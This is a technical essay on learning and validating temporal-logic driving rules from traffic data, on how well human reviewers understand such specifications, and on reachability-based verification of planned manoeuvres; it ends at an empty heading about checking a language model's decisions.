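Suppose five recorded drivers had shortest headways of 1.8, 1.4, 2.1, 1.6 and 1.5 seconds. All five satisfy the rule that headway must be at least p seconds when p = 1.4. They also satisfy it when p is 1, 0 or −100, because lowering p makes the rule easier to satisfy. Asarin and colleagues use the term *validity domain* for the set of parameter values that fit the data, which here contains every value up to and including 1.4.

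Choosing the value of p with the highest robustness would be a mistake, because it favours the loosest rule. The closest follower passes with a robustness of 0 at p = 1.4, but with a robustness of 101.4 at p = −100. *TeLEx*, by Jha, Tiwari and colleagues, gives a similar example about how far a car slows down within 6 seconds of starting to turn. A speed limit of 8 fits the trace exactly and has a robustness of 0, while a meaningless limit of 1,000 has a robustness of 992.

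Their remedy is to look for a *tight* formula, one that every trace satisfies but that would fail on some trace if its numbers were slightly stricter. For a single comparison with robustness r, they score tightness as

θ(r) = 1 / (r + e^(−βr)) − e^(−r)

The score is negative if the trace violates the comparison, peaks just inside the boundary, and sinks towards zero as the slack grows. With β = 10, the closest follower's headway of 1.4 seconds gives these scores:

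| p (s) | Robustness r | Tightness θ |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | −0.1 | −0.72 |
| 1.4 | 0 | 0 |
| 1.16 | 0.24 | 2.24 |
| 1.0 | 0.4 | 1.72 |
| 0 | 1.4 | 0.47 |
| −100 | 101.4 | 0.01 |

The best value is about 1.16 seconds. Raising β to 20 moves it to about 1.25, and higher values bring it closer to 1.4 but make the optimisation less numerically stable. Because the score is a smooth function, standard gradient methods can maximise it, and Jha and colleagues found them 30 to 100 times faster than searching without gradients.

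It isn't obvious that a validator should want a tight formula. Asarin and colleagues point out that values deep inside the validity domain may be safer, since the formula then still holds after small changes in the data. With p = 1.4, a driver who drops to 1.39 seconds even once violates the rule, but lowering p to 1.16 permits closer following than any of the five drivers ever practised.

If a template has two blanks, several pairs of values can also fit the same trace tightly. Suppose the template is "after a cut-in, the headway is at least p again within s seconds", and a driver's headway recovers to 0.9 seconds after 2 seconds, 1.2 after 3, and 1.5 after 4. The (s, p) pairs (2, 0.9), (3, 1.2) and (4, 1.5) all fit tightly. The trace gives no reason to prefer one, so someone has to decide whether a quick recovery matters more than a full one.

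Computing the whole validity domain can also be slow. Asarin and colleagues' exact method hit its ten-minute limit on a formula with three blanks and a signal of only 32 samples. They handled 1,024 samples by testing selected combinations of values with an ordinary monitor. If one combination fails, every stricter combination fails too, so one failed test rules out a whole region. *Efficient parametric identification for STL* (Bakhirkin, Ferrere and Maler, 2018) later presented another algorithm for the same task.

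### One reckless driver

If we add a sixth driver who at one point follows with a headway of 0.3 seconds, a rule that all six satisfy needs p ≤ 0.3. At 30 m/s, the gap required by the tightest such rule falls from 42 metres to 9.

More data doesn't help, because an extra trace can lower the tightest value of p that fits every trace but can never raise it. A rule fitted to thousands of vehicles is only as strict as the worst driver among them allows. Driving logs record only what happened and don't include examples of drives that should never happen, so both Asarin and colleagues and Jha and colleagues treat every trace as an example of acceptable driving, including a tailgater's.

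One solution is to let the formula get some traces wrong. *Learning Linear Temporal Specifications from Demonstrations with Uncertainty* (Fahim, Lagoa and Meira-Góes, 2026) describes a version of the problem in which the engineer sets the maximum share of traces that the formula may misclassify. In the headway example, a limit of 20% lets the learner drop one trace in six, which brings the tightest p back to 1.4. A limit of 35% lets it drop two, which raises p to 1.5, so an ordinary driver violates the formula. The engineer therefore has to decide how many drivers to treat as reckless before looking at their driving.

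A headway of 0.3 seconds could also be a radar fault. To handle such faults, Fahim and colleagues consider every trace that differs from the recorded one in at most a set number of places, and require the formula to fit at least one of them. This is right for a faulty reading but would dismiss real tailgating as an error, so someone has to watch the video to know which it was.

### Labelled good and bad traces

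If reviewers have marked each trace as acceptable or unacceptable, the unacceptable traces also set a lower bound on p. Suppose the worst acceptable trace has a headway of 1.4 seconds and the best unacceptable one has 0.9 seconds. Any p between these values separates the two groups, and p = −100 no longer fits.

Labels also make it possible to learn part of the formula's structure, most simply with a decision tree whose questions are STL formulas. Imagine ten drives, six acceptable and four not. The computer tries templates from a list, fits their numbers, and keeps the question that best separates the groups. It might start with "is the headway always at least 1 second?" Five acceptable drives and one unacceptable drive pass. A second question, "is the speed always at most 14 m/s?", singles out the unacceptable one. Among the four that failed the first question, one is acceptable because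 its driver restored the gap within 3 seconds each time, so a question about recovery separates that drive from the rest. Reading along the branches that end in "acceptable" gives the formula:

(□ (headway ≥ 1) ∧ □ (speed ≤ 14)) ∨ (¬□ (headway ≥ 1) ∧ □ (headway < 1 → ◇[0,3] (headway ≥ 1)))

This is still readable, but a tree with five levels of questions can have 32 endings. Trees also only combine ready-made templates with "and", "or" and "not", so they cannot produce a new kind of pattern over time. *Synthesizing Trajectory Queries from Examples* (Mell, Bastani and colleagues, 2023) gives this limit as a reason for not using them. If nobody had put the recovery template on the list, the tree above could not have included that exception.

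Neural methods build a network with the same structure as a formula. Some units compute comparisons, while others replace "always" with a softened minimum over time and "eventually" with a softened maximum. Training adjusts the thresholds and the weight of each part, and the engineer then drops the parts with negligible weight and reads off the rest. *Active Learning of Temporal Specifications through Distinguishing Queries* (Roy and Huang, 2026) lists these methods and decision trees as the existing ways to learn STL. Because the softened operators only approximate the real ones, the engineer should recheck the final formula against the labelled traces with an ordinary monitor.

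Ho, Krishna and Madnani (2026), in *On Synthesis of Metric Interval Temporal Logics*, learn specifications without templates. They start with pairs of traces, one good and one bad, that have the same events in the same order, such as a task that finishes after 3.5 time units and one that finishes after 12.5. A learner that ignores clock times cannot distinguish them. Their algorithm finds two events whose separation in time falls on different sides of a whole number in the two traces, and turns that difference into a new true-or-false statement, such as "this happened within the last 4 time units". Once it has enough of these statements, an existing learner for untimed logic can find a formula that separates the good traces from the bad. They prove that the method finds such a formula whenever a timed automaton, a standard model of systems with clocks, could separate them.

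A formula can separate the sets without capturing a general rule. Ho and colleagues note that, for untimed traces, a long "or" that spells out every good trace always separates them, but such a formula only restates the data. Learning algorithms therefore usually search for the smallest formula that fits. A validator should also keep some labelled drives out of the learning and test the formula on those.

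### Unlabelled traffic

Most recorded traffic has no labels, and nobody has written a rule template for it. In *Mining Road Traffic Rules with Signal Temporal Logic and Grammar-Based Genetic Programming*, Pigozzi, Medvet and Nenzi (2021) tried to learn both the structure and the numerical values of rules from such data. They used recordings of 5,678 vehicles on about 500 metres of the I-80 freeway in Emeryville, California, taken as traffic built up in the late afternoon of 13 April 2005. They computed each vehicle's speed and its distance to the nearest neighbour in eight directions, and cut the recordings into overlapping 20-second windows.

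Genetic programming then searched for the formula with the smallest average *absolute* robustness. Each of ten runs evolved 500 formulas over 50 generations and took about an hour. The best formulas had a median score of 0.063, on a scale from 0 for a perfect fit to 1 for the worst possible violation. One of them, with distances in feet and speed in feet per second, is:

(S < 69.59) ∧ (E > 25.12) ∧ ¬(NW < 104.98) ∧ (vel < 37.93)

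Traffic runs east, so E is the distance to the car in front. The formula requires at least 8 metres to that car, at most 21 metres to the neighbour on the south side, at least 32 metres to the one in the north-west, and a speed below 42 km/h. Pigozzi and colleagues say that their formulas closely mimic a car stuck in dense traffic, which is a fair description. The formula would be absurd as a rule of the road, since no car has a duty to stay close to its neighbour. The paper also sets any distance above 485 feet to minus infinity, so a car with an empty road ahead violates "E > 25.12" if the formula is read literally.

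Much of this follows from minimising absolute robustness, which treats a narrow pass and a narrow failure alike, so the search puts the boundary through the middle of the data. For the five drivers above, the p that minimises the average absolute robustness is the median, 1.6 seconds, and two of the five break the resulting rule. Adding the tailgater barely changes the result, because any value from 1.5 to 1.6 seconds is then optimal. Reckless drivers therefore have little effect on the rule, but it only describes typical driving. In the I-80 results, the robustness values cluster on both sides of zero, so many ordinary drivers violate the mined formulas. A validator could use the formulas to compare traffic in two cities, as Pigozzi and colleagues also suggest, but not to pass or fail a car.

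They judged readability by inspecting the formulas and by size, with a median of 52.5 nodes in the tree that generates each formula. Part of another mined formula, ¬((E < 158.36) ∧ (N > 42.48)), forbids being within 158 feet of the car in front while being more than 42 feet from the northern neighbour. The paper explains it as an instruction to stay within 158 feet of the first and at least 42 feet from the second, which is the combination that the formula forbids. This mismatch suggests caution about their judgement of readability.

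### A teacher who answers questions

Labelling thousands of drives is expensive, and many of the labels would add no information. Roy and Huang's learner instead constructs its own examples for a teacher to label. It lists every formula up to a certain size that agrees with the labels so far, takes the one it currently ranks highest and an alternative, and constructs a trace on which the two disagree. The teacher labels that trace as acceptable or unacceptable, which rules out at least one of the formulas.

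For following distance, the leading candidate might be "the gap is never short" and the alternative "whenever the gap is short, it is eventually long again". If another car cuts in and the ego vehicle then falls back, the drive violates the first specification but satisfies the second. The teacher only has to judge that drive, which is much easier than judging a formula. The method uses sequences of true-or-false events, so someone must already have defined "short", and it cannot learn time limits such as "within 3 seconds".

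In tests on 36 target formulas, the full version of the learner always found a formula equivalent to the target, sometimes from more than five million candidates. It needed an average of 16.2 labels, including 10 to get started, when it could invent any trace, and 12.5 when the traces had to be possible in a small simulated world. The teacher could also give hints, such as "something required is missing". When hints narrowed the search, correct ones reduced the number of labels needed by up to 16%, but with wrong ones the learner found the target in only 43 of 80 runs in the simulated worlds. Wrong hints did not cause such failures when they only changed the order in which the learner compared rival formulas.

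Checking a learned rule on randomly chosen drives may not reveal that the rule is wrong. A quicker version of the learner stopped early in the simulated worlds and returned a wrong formula in 135 runs. Sixty random tests exposed the error in 3 of these runs, and 300 tests exposed it in 21. The undetected formulas disagreed with the target on at most 0.2% of random traces, but in driving, those traces could easily include the dangerous cases.

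The teacher in these experiments was a program that had access to the target and made no errors, and none of the targets was a traffic rule.

Mell and colleagues use real traffic filmed by fixed cameras in Tokyo and Warsaw. Their system, Quivr, learns *queries* that pick out a manoeuvre, such as one car following another closely. It starts from 2 positive and 10 negative examples, then selects 25 more recorded trajectories to be labelled, each time choosing the one on which the remaining candidate queries are most evenly split. To fill in a query's thresholds, it calculates the exact value at which the query would stop matching an example, which was 5 times faster than finding that value by binary search.

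They measure success by the F1 score, which is 1 when a query finds every instance and nothing else. After all 25 labels, the score was above 0.9 on 15 of 17 tasks, 10 of which concerned driving and the rest mice and ships. On the task of finding two cars that stay close together in neighbouring lanes, the score rose from 0.07 to 1.00, compared with 0.12 when the examples to label were chosen randomly and 0.20 for a transformer network. But on the task of finding a car that turns into an occupied lane, the score fell from 0.60 to 0.18 as labels were added, so choosing the most informative examples does not always improve the score. Most of the labels came from queries the researchers had written by hand, so human disagreement was absent here too.

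A Quivr query detects an event but doesn't determine whether it was wrong. A validator can use the query as the "whenever" part of a rule, for instance to find every unprotected turn in a recording, and then write the required behaviour separately.

### Repairing an existing rule

*Grammar-Constrained Refinement of Safety Operational Rules Using Language in the Loop* (Gaaloul, Ghazal and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model to repair rules that no longer match test results. The rules predict from the test conditions whether a run will pass, so they contain no temporal operators. For each wrong prediction, the method searches for the smallest change to the inputs that makes the outcome agree with the rule. The model receives the original and changed inputs, the old rule and a grammar, and proposes a small edit to the rule. If the edit breaks the grammar or contradicts other rules, the model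 tries again.

A lane-keeping system ran 198 times in simulation. A rule that genetic programming had learned earlier gave the wrong verdict on 27 of those runs. Eight language models from 2025 each repaired the rule, reducing its wrong verdicts to zero.

That perfect score is weak evidence that the rule is sound, because the same 198 runs were used to repair the rule and to grade it. Some models also narrowed "greater than 0" to "between 0 and 8", which the stated operating conditions did not support. One added a new variable, and another added formatting that broke the required structure. Expert ratings also showed that a good explanation is poor evidence of a good rule. Claude Sonnet 4.5 got the top score of 1.0 for its explanation, but 0.2 for staying within the known conditions and 0 for keeping the change small. GPT-5 in its thinking mode got 0.5 for its explanation, 1.0 for staying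 within the known conditions and 0.9 for keeping the change small. Newer models probably make fewer formatting errors, but they run the same risk of fitting the test runs too closely.

In the paper's introductory example, the rule predicts a pass when the car in front is less than 5 units away. After a failure at 4.2 units and a pass at 4.0, the repair changes the limit to 4.1. The new rule fits both runs, but it still oddly makes closeness to the car ahead a condition for safety. Gaaloul and colleagues say that a repaired rule is only a hypothesis and doesn't authorise anyone to widen the limits of safe operation.

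### Common driving and correct driving

The main objection to learning rules from traffic is that a specification should define how people ought to drive, and recordings only show how they do. Maierhofer and colleagues found that more than a third of the motorway vehicles they checked were following too closely, as they defined it. A rule fitted to all of that traffic would have counted every one of those vehicles as compliant.

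Near-crashes are also scarce. If one drive in 10,000 contains one, a recording of 5,678 drives has a 57% chance of containing none. The learner would then have no evidence of where hard driving becomes dangerous and no examples of good behaviour in an emergency. Without those examples, a tight rule can be too strict. If no recorded driver braked harder than 4 m/s², the tightest braking rule that fits the data forbids anything harder, and a monitor would flag a violation when a car braked at 8 m/s² to avoid a child.

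Expert review is the simplest response. An engineer who reads "stay within 21 metres of your neighbour" or "be closer than 4.1" should reject it at once. Review works best for catching reversed inequalities and irrelevant conditions. It is much worse at catching wrong numbers, because 1.16 seconds and 1.4 seconds look equally sensible. It also depends on reviewers reading the formula correctly, and they may not, given that the I-80 paper explains a formula backwards.

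Engineers can also hold the legal rules fixed and learn only what the law leaves open. Jha and colleagues' templates accept upper and lower limits for each blank. If the law, once formalised, required a headway of at least 1 second, the engineer would enter 1 as the lower limit for p. With the tailgater in the data, no permitted value would fit all six traces, so the engineer would see a conflict instead of getting a weaker rule without warning. This works well where the law contains a usable number. Where the law says only "sufficient distance", which is where learning seemed most attractive, the engineer has no limit to enter.

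Simulation can supply the missing near-crashes, but a rule fitted to them may end up allowing them. *Mining Requirements from Closed-Loop Models*, a set of slides on parametric STL, describes a loop that finds the tightest values, searches for simulated behaviour that violates them, adds it to the data and fits again until the search finds no more violations. Each round loosens the rule to allow the behaviour it found, so the final formula is a good summary of what the system does, including anything it does badly.

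To learn what the system should do, the engineer needs a separate test of failure, such as a collision. Suppose both cars travel at 20 m/s, and the ego vehicle keeps the learned headway of 1.16 seconds, or 23.2 metres. Under the RSS assumptions used earlier, with the ego vehicle braking at 6 m/s², the worst case requires 23.9 metres. A simulation of that case ends in a collision, and the engineer can add it as a bad trace, which raises p to about 1.2. But if the ego vehicle brakes at only 4 m/s², it needs 43 metres, which is more than the 42 metres kept by the most careful of the five drivers. With this test, the value of p depends on the braking assumption rather than on the recorded driving.

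Recorded driving is better evidence for assumptions about other road users, because those assumptions are about what people actually do. RSS needs a value for the hardest braking to expect from the car in front, and a tight upper limit fitted to recorded traffic provides it. A reckless driver in the recording makes the required gap longer, which is safer. If one recorded car brakes at 9 m/s² instead of 8, the gap in the example grows from 24 metres to 27. But a recording without any emergency stops still makes the limit too low and the gap too short.

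## Testing whether reviewers understand a specification

Whether engineers write a rule by hand or learn it from traffic, a reviewer has to read it and decide if it permits only acceptable driving. The case for formal specifications assumes that people can do this. In *STL*, Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023) looked for evidence in papers from 2012 to 2022 and found 25 that presented formal specifications as interpretable. Three cited social science research in support, but none of the 25 had tested the claim on anyone except its own authors.

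"Interpretable" can refer to several tasks, some much harder than others. This applies to the recovery rule from the first section, "whenever the gap is below 10 metres, it is at least 10 metres again within 2 seconds".

| Task | Question for the reviewer | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Reading | What does the formula mean? | Putting the recovery formula into English |
| Checking a trace | Does this drive satisfy the formula? | Seeing that gaps of 18, 14, 11, 9, 12 and 16 metres pass |
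| Foreseeing | Is every drive that satisfies the formula acceptable? | Realising that gaps of 12, 1, 12, 1, 12 and 1 metres also pass |

Validating a specification depends on reviewers foreseeing the situations in which it will apply. A reviewer can read a rule correctly and check it correctly against one drive, but still approve it because they didn't think of another drive that would reveal a problem.

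### Foreseeing what a formula permits

Siu and his co-authors at MIT Lincoln Laboratory tested how well 62 adults could foresee the outcomes a specification allows in a game of capture the flag on a grid. The blue team had to reach the flag and bring it home while avoiding the red players, who never moved. Participants saw a starting position and an STL formula that constrained the blue team's movements, then chose one of three answers: the formula guarantees a win, no plan can satisfy it, or some plan satisfies it but loses. After a tutorial with practice questions, each person judged 30 cases drawn at random from a set of 60 and earned 67 cents for every correct answer.

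Participants scored an average of 13.6 out of 30, or 45%, with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points. This was above the 33% expected from random guessing but below the score of about 50% expected from answering "valid" every time, since half of the 60 formulas were valid.

Many of the errors were of the more dangerous kind, in which a participant accepted a formula that allowed blue to lose. Participants misjudged these formulas more often than not, though they were usually right about valid ones. Siu and colleagues suggest that people may have looked for one winning plan and stopped when they found it. A reviewer with the same habit would approve a traffic rule after picturing one sensible drive that obeys it.

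Participants saw each formula in one of three formats: raw symbols, indented text with English words in place of the symbols, or a decision tree. They tended to prefer the text, but the format made no significant difference to their accuracy, so unfamiliar symbols were probably not the main obstacle. The length and nesting of the formulas made no significant difference either, although all were fairly short (17 to 49 symbols).

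Participants' confidence was almost no help in predicting whether they were right. They were more confident in their correct answers than in their wrong ones, but by less than a tenth of a standard deviation. The thirteen participants who said they were familiar with formal methods (mathematical techniques for specifying and proving what a system does) were very confident, and their confidence did not differ significantly between right and wrong answers. Familiarity with formal methods correlated weakly with higher scores (a rank correlation of 0.28).

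### Asking people to construct examples

In a follow-up study, *STL*, Hurley, Paleja and colleagues (2024) tried to make people explore a formula before judging it. The 55 participants played a simpler game, in which one robot had to reach a goal within 30 steps without coming within one space of a stationary opponent. Each person judged ten formulas as valid or invalid. A control group only gave answers. Two other groups first had to draw paths that obeyed the formula, either three winning paths before answering "valid" or one losing path before answering "invalid". For one of these groups, a monitor rejected any path that broke the formula.

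Overall accuracy was 65%, with a standard deviation of 15 points. The control group scored 62%, the group that drew paths without feedback 66%, and the group that drew with feedback 67%. These differences were not significant, although drawing increased the time people spent from 20 minutes to between 36 and 40. Each group had only about 15 people after the researchers excluded eight who had given up. Based on a rough calculation from the published averages and spreads, the true effect of drawing with feedback could be anywhere from a loss of 6 points to a gain of 16. A dramatic improvement is therefore unlikely, but a useful one is still possible.

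The paths participants drew may explain why drawing helped so little. Without feedback, 34% of the paths broke the formula they were supposed to obey, sometimes by a single timestep and sometimes because the participant had ignored part of it. Correct answers were more likely than wrong ones to come with paths that obeyed the formula when the formula was valid, but less likely when it was invalid. A participant could draw three permitted, winning paths and conclude that the formula was valid without ever finding the losing one. Others correctly answered "invalid" for the wrong reason, supporting their answer with a path that the formula forbade.

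The 45% and 65% figures are not comparable, so the rise does not necessarily show progress. Guessing would score 33% in the first experiment, which had three options, and 50% in the second, which had two. If a formula allowed a losing plan, a participant who answered "no plan can satisfy it" got no credit in the first experiment, but any "invalid" answer would have been correct in the second. The second experiment also used a simpler game but longer formulas (43 to 97 symbols), and its results exclude people who gave up.

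One could correct for guessing by measuring how far people got from the guessing score towards a perfect score, which gives 18% for the first experiment and 30% for the second. But if the baseline for the first experiment is the 50% earned by always answering "valid", its result becomes minus 9%. Even a fair correction would not remove the difference between the games.

Hurley and colleagues also did not clearly reproduce the tendency to approve invalid formulas. Accuracy did not differ significantly between valid and invalid formulas, so the size of this bias remains uncertain.

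### Common misreadings

*Little Tricky Logic* (Greenman, Saarinen and colleagues, 2022) surveyed students of applied logic and researchers who already knew linear temporal logic, the older relative of STL. The project began after two of its authors heard a roboticist make a mistake while introducing the language, and nobody in the audience noticed. The main results come from 68 students and 29 researchers, who answered questions about coloured lights or a toy locomotive. The paper reports separate results for reading formulas, checking traces and writing formulas.

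Students were wrong about 24% of the time when translating formulas into English, and researchers 15%. When writing formulas from English, students were wrong 47% of the time and researchers 28%. Checking traces seems to have been easier, with 82 identified misreadings in 728 answers. Writing was about twice as error-prone as reading, so a formula may well be wrong before it reaches a reviewer.

Several of the misreadings have direct equivalents in driving rules:

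| Mistaken belief | Driving rule | Drive that exposes the mistake |
|---|---|---|
| "Until" does not require the awaited event to happen. | The car stands still until the pedestrian is 5 m away. | The car stands still, but the pedestrian never moves away. The reader expects a pass, and the drive fails. |
| "Always" goes without saying. | gap ≥ 10 | The gap starts at 18 m and shrinks to 2 m. The reader expects a failure, but the drive passes because the formula covers only the first moment. |
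| "Eventually" refers to the first occasion. | ◇ (the car brakes hard, and never does so again) | The car brakes hard five times. The reader expects a failure, but the drive passes because the fifth time fits. |

About half of the 57 students in one round misread "until" in this way when translating. Leaving out "always" was the most common mistake in writing. Four answers from researchers contained the "eventually" mistake, and Greenman and colleagues also found it in a published robotics paper.

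Another misreading concerns "whenever". One formula required that whenever a red light was on, it would be off in the next step and on again in the step after. Eight answers described a light that blinks forever, but a light that never comes on also satisfies the formula. Greenman and colleagues think people might have avoided this error if the survey had also asked for one trace that satisfies the formula and one that violates it.

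Siu and colleagues reanalysed the trace-checking answers from this study. People did better than in capture the flag, but they had more trouble recognising traces that violated a formula than traces that satisfied it. Reviewers may therefore be somewhat biased towards approval even when they have only one drive to consider.

### Narrower tasks and easier notations

People without training in logic can do well if the task is narrow and the interface is good. In *ASQ-IT* (Amitai, Amir and Avni, 2024), users describe a manoeuvre of a simulated car with drop-down menus. For example, a user can specify that the car starts in lane 1 behind another vehicle, ends in lane 4, and at some point is no longer behind any vehicle. The software turns this description into a temporal-logic formula and plays recorded clips that match it.

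The researchers asked forty members of the public to match such queries with clips or plain-language descriptions, choosing from four options each time. On four of the six questions, about 90% answered correctly. Around 90% of the wrong answers came from confusing "behind" with "in front of", or from misunderstanding or ignoring the condition on what happens between the start and end of the clip.

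This result is compatible with the 45% from capture the flag. The participants had to recognise which of four options matched, but they did not have to judge whether every clip matching a query would show acceptable driving.

In a second experiment by Amitai and colleagues, which came closer to validation, thirteen graduate students looked for the situation that triggered a fault in the simulated car's driving. Four of the eight who could query the clips named the exact trigger in their final answer, compared with one of the five who watched a fixed selection. Four of those five had included the right trigger among their first guesses, but three later abandoned it for a vaguer one. The groups are too small for firm conclusions, but the ability to look for clips that would refute a guess seems to have helped.

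Notation can also make specifications easier to read and write. In two controlled experiments with 216 participants in total, Czepa and Zdun (2020), in *On the Understandability of Temporal Properties Formalized in Linear Temporal Logic*, found that people understood ready-made patterns, such as "whenever P happens, S follows", better than temporal logic. Czepa, Amiri and colleagues had 215 participants write compliance rules, and those who used patterns made fewer mistakes. Luo and Liu (2024), in *Simultaneous Task Allocation and Planning for Multi-Robots under Hierarchical Temporal Logic Specifications*, report that users found complex robot tasks easier to understand as a hierarchy of short formulas than as one long formula.

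These findings seem to conflict with the capture-the-flag experiment, where format made no significant difference. Patterns and hierarchies may help because they break a rule into familiar parts, while the indented text and trees only changed the layout of the same logic. Another possibility is that better notation helps people read a rule but not foresee its consequences. Either way, engineers have good reason to write rules with patterns, but they shouldn't assume that this solves validation.

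### Grid worlds and real reviewers

The two foreseeing experiments used grid-world games, and neither tested driving engineers on driving rules. Most participants were new to formal methods. In the first experiment, 49 of the 62 were unfamiliar with them, and in the second, only seven rated their familiarity above 3 out of 5.

Such engineers might do better, since someone who has spent years studying near-misses may notice at once that the recovery rule allows a one-metre gap. But knowledge of the subject can also mislead. According to Siu and colleagues, earlier experiments found that computer scientists trained in the specification language Z fell back on everyday reasoning when a formula referred to real things. A reviewer who sees a predicate called "safe distance" may likewise assume it means what a good driver would consider safe. Driving is also more complicated than either game, in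 which the opponents never moved.

Both experiments gave people only one session. Hurley and colleagues point out that much of the research showing strong benefits from similar teaching methods covers a semester or more, so longer training might produce better reviewers. Siu and colleagues suggest that training from auditing or quality assurance, where people learn to find ways around rules, might suit the task better than more training in logic.

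A computer can do some of this foreseeing. It could have found the right answer in both games, because the conditions for winning were exact. Engineers can also use a computer to check whether one rule guarantees another, such as "no collision", at least in simple models. But they need human reviewers for whatever nobody has formalised yet. For example, the drive with the one-metre gaps involves no collision, so a computer would report a problem only if someone had already thought to forbid such gaps.

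### A review procedure

The experiments suggest measuring reviewers' error rates, as one would an instrument's. The following procedure does this, though none of the studies above tested all of it together.

The reviewer starts with about ten short drives, some that barely satisfy the rule and some that barely violate it. Before seeing the monitor's verdict on each drive, the reviewer answers two questions: "Does this drive satisfy the rule?" and "Is this drive acceptable?" A wrong answer to the first question means the reviewer has misread the formula. If the first answer is right but the second disagrees with the monitor, the rule itself may be faulty.

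Hurley and colleagues propose generating such borderline drives by searching automatically for low robustness, but they have not tested whether this helps. Searching only for low robustness would also miss some of the worst cases. For example, gaps of 30, 1, 30, 1, 30 and 1 metres satisfy the recovery rule with a high score of +20. The set should therefore include drives that satisfy the rule but are extreme in other ways, such as having the smallest gap or the hardest braking.

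Next, the reviewer tries to construct an unacceptable drive that obeys the rule, and the monitor checks whether it does. One participant in the second grid-world experiment did something similar by imagining a "suicidal" robot that wanted to be caught. A reviewer of driving rules could imagine a driver who is as dangerous as the rule allows. Participants in that experiment could choose to draw winning paths instead, so it did not test a compulsory search for counterexamples. The optional version brought no significant gain. The argument for this step is that one confirmed counterexample proves the rule inadequate, however unreliable reviewers are on average, although failing to find one proves very little.

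The engineers also mix in control rules with planted faults, such as a reversed inequality, a missing "always", an "or" in place of an "and", or a time limit ten times too long. Reviewers know that some rules are faulty, but not which or how many. This should discourage them from approving rules without checking them, though these studies did not test it in an engineering review. Siu and colleagues suggest a variant, also untested, in which reviewers see several versions of a rule and pick the valid one.

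Finally, the engineers record wrong approvals and wrong rejections separately. If 2 of 20 rules are faulty, a reviewer who approves all 20 is 90% accurate but misses both faults. Planting more faults gives a more precise estimate of how often a reviewer misses them. A reviewer who catches all 10 planted faults could still have a true miss rate as high as 26%, at 95% confidence. Catching 30 out of 30 lowers that limit to about 10%. Both figures assume that planted faults are as hard to spot as real ones, which is also untested.

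Adding a second reviewer helps less than it would if reviewers missed faults independently. If two reviewers each miss 40% of faults independently, both will miss 16% of them. But if both tend to approve whatever looks reasonable, they will overlook many of the same faults, and the share missed by both could approach 40%. Giving both reviewers the same planted faults shows how many they both miss.

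## Proving that a planned manoeuvre obeys a rule

A reviewer can approve a manoeuvre without thinking of a situation in which it goes wrong. A formal proof covers every situation that fits its mathematical model. In *Formal Certification Methods for Automated Vehicle Safety Assessment*, Zhao, Yurtsever and colleagues (2022) compare proof with simulation and road tests. They judge that proof covers the most situations, but that its models match reality the least.

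Proof suits a driving system's planner better than its perception software. In a typical design, the perception software turns camera and radar data into a list of nearby objects, and the planner then chooses a path and speed. A plan consists of positions and speeds, and most driving rules refer to these too, so a computer can check exactly whether the plan obeys them. The computer can check each plan during the drive, before the car carries it out, or engineers can prove in advance that a way of driving is safe at every speed and distance.

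### Reachability analysis

Checking plans during the drive usually relies on *reachability analysis*, which calculates every position a road user could reach within a given time. A plan passes if the space the car will occupy never overlaps the space any other road user could occupy at the same moment. Althoff and Dolan (2014), in *Online Verification of Automated Road Vehicles Using Reachability Analysis*, tested this on an automated car at Carnegie Mellon University.

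Suppose the ego vehicle is travelling at 10 m/s and a pedestrian stands 15.5 metres ahead and 4.5 metres to the side of its path. This example uses the limits from Pek and Althoff's *Fail-safe Motion Planning for Online Verification of Autonomous Vehicles Using Convex Optimization*, which assumes that pedestrians move at up to 2 m/s and that the 5.2-metre car reacts in 0.3 seconds and brakes at up to 4 m/s².

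The computer first works out where the pedestrian could be after t seconds, which is anywhere within a circle of radius 2t metres. The circle reaches the car's path after 2.25 seconds. It is an *over-approximation*, because it includes places that a real person, who needs time to start walking, could not reach so soon. According to *The accident preventers* (2020), a press release from the Technical University of Munich, such simplified models make the calculation fast enough to use while driving. They can make the check reject a safe plan, but not accept one that could end in a collision under the model.

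Next, the computer works out where the ego vehicle will be. At a steady 10 m/s, its front bumper draws level with the pedestrian after 1.55 seconds and its rear bumper after 2.07 seconds. The car therefore passes before the pedestrian could step into its path, so the plan is safe. If the pedestrian stood only 4 metres from the path, the circle would reach the path after 2 seconds, while the car was still passing, and the check would reject the plan.

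The car then needs a *fallback*, an emergency manoeuvre that the computer has already checked. Stopping from 10 m/s takes 15.5 metres, 3 for reaction and 12.5 for braking, so the car must start its emergency stop now. Pek and Althoff's system searches every plan for this last safe moment and attaches a fallback that starts there. The fallback may brake or swerve, but it must end in a state in which the car can stay safe indefinitely, such as standing still where stopping is permitted.

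This gives a proof by induction that the car stays safe. The car starts at a standstill, which counts as safe in the model. In each planning cycle, either the computer verifies a new plan with its own fallback, or the car continues with the last verified plan, whose fallback is still valid. The fallback also makes the method less cautious, because only the first part of a long plan and the fallback have to pass. The whole plan rarely would, since the pedestrian's circle has a radius of 10 metres after 5 seconds.

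### Tests in Munich

In *Using online verification to prevent autonomous vehicles from causing accidents* (2020), Pek, Manzinger and colleagues used this method to guarantee what they call legal safety, which means that the car never causes an accident as long as other road users obey the traffic rules. In tests on critical situations recorded in city traffic, the simulated car carried out only safe manoeuvres, even with a planner that was unaware of other traffic.

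*Provably Safe Motion Planning for Autonomous Vehicles Through Online Verification* (Pek, 2020) describes three recorded scenarios from Munich in detail. In the first, the car wants to turn left across oncoming traffic and a cycle lane. For about 3 seconds, the check cannot rule out a collision, so the fallback prepares to stop the car at the junction. Once a cyclist has passed, the check succeeds and the car turns ahead of the oncoming traffic. In the second, the car changes lanes and always has a fallback ready but never needs it. In the third, a pedestrian looks at a phone and then walks into the road, and the fallback slows the car down in time.

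Pek and Althoff also made 127 test drives in a BMW, using foam obstacles and simulated road users. In some of them, they had the planner choose random speeds and make the car weave from side to side. The car avoided a collision every time.

To measure how often the method would interfere with normal driving, the researchers recorded a person driving 17 kilometres between two BMW sites and checked the driver's inputs afterwards. Of four drives, they report on the one that would have triggered the most interventions. The driving passed 98.36% of 6,157 safety checks. The other 101 checks would have triggered a fallback, and the researchers examined each by hand.

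They judged 47 of these interventions to be justified. In 26 cases the driver was following too closely, in 18 the car's picture of its surroundings was too uncertain, and in 3 a pedestrian had suddenly entered the road. Of the 54 unjustified interventions, 33 happened because the model lacked right-of-way rules, and 14 because the optimisation software failed to find a fallback that existed. The other 7 came from one car that turned into a parking area missing from the map. The longest unjustified intervention would have lasted 1.75 seconds and slowed the car by about 30%. This is a tolerable amount of interference, but the study provides little evidence about missed dangers, since nothing went wrong on the drive.

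### Checking a language model's decisions

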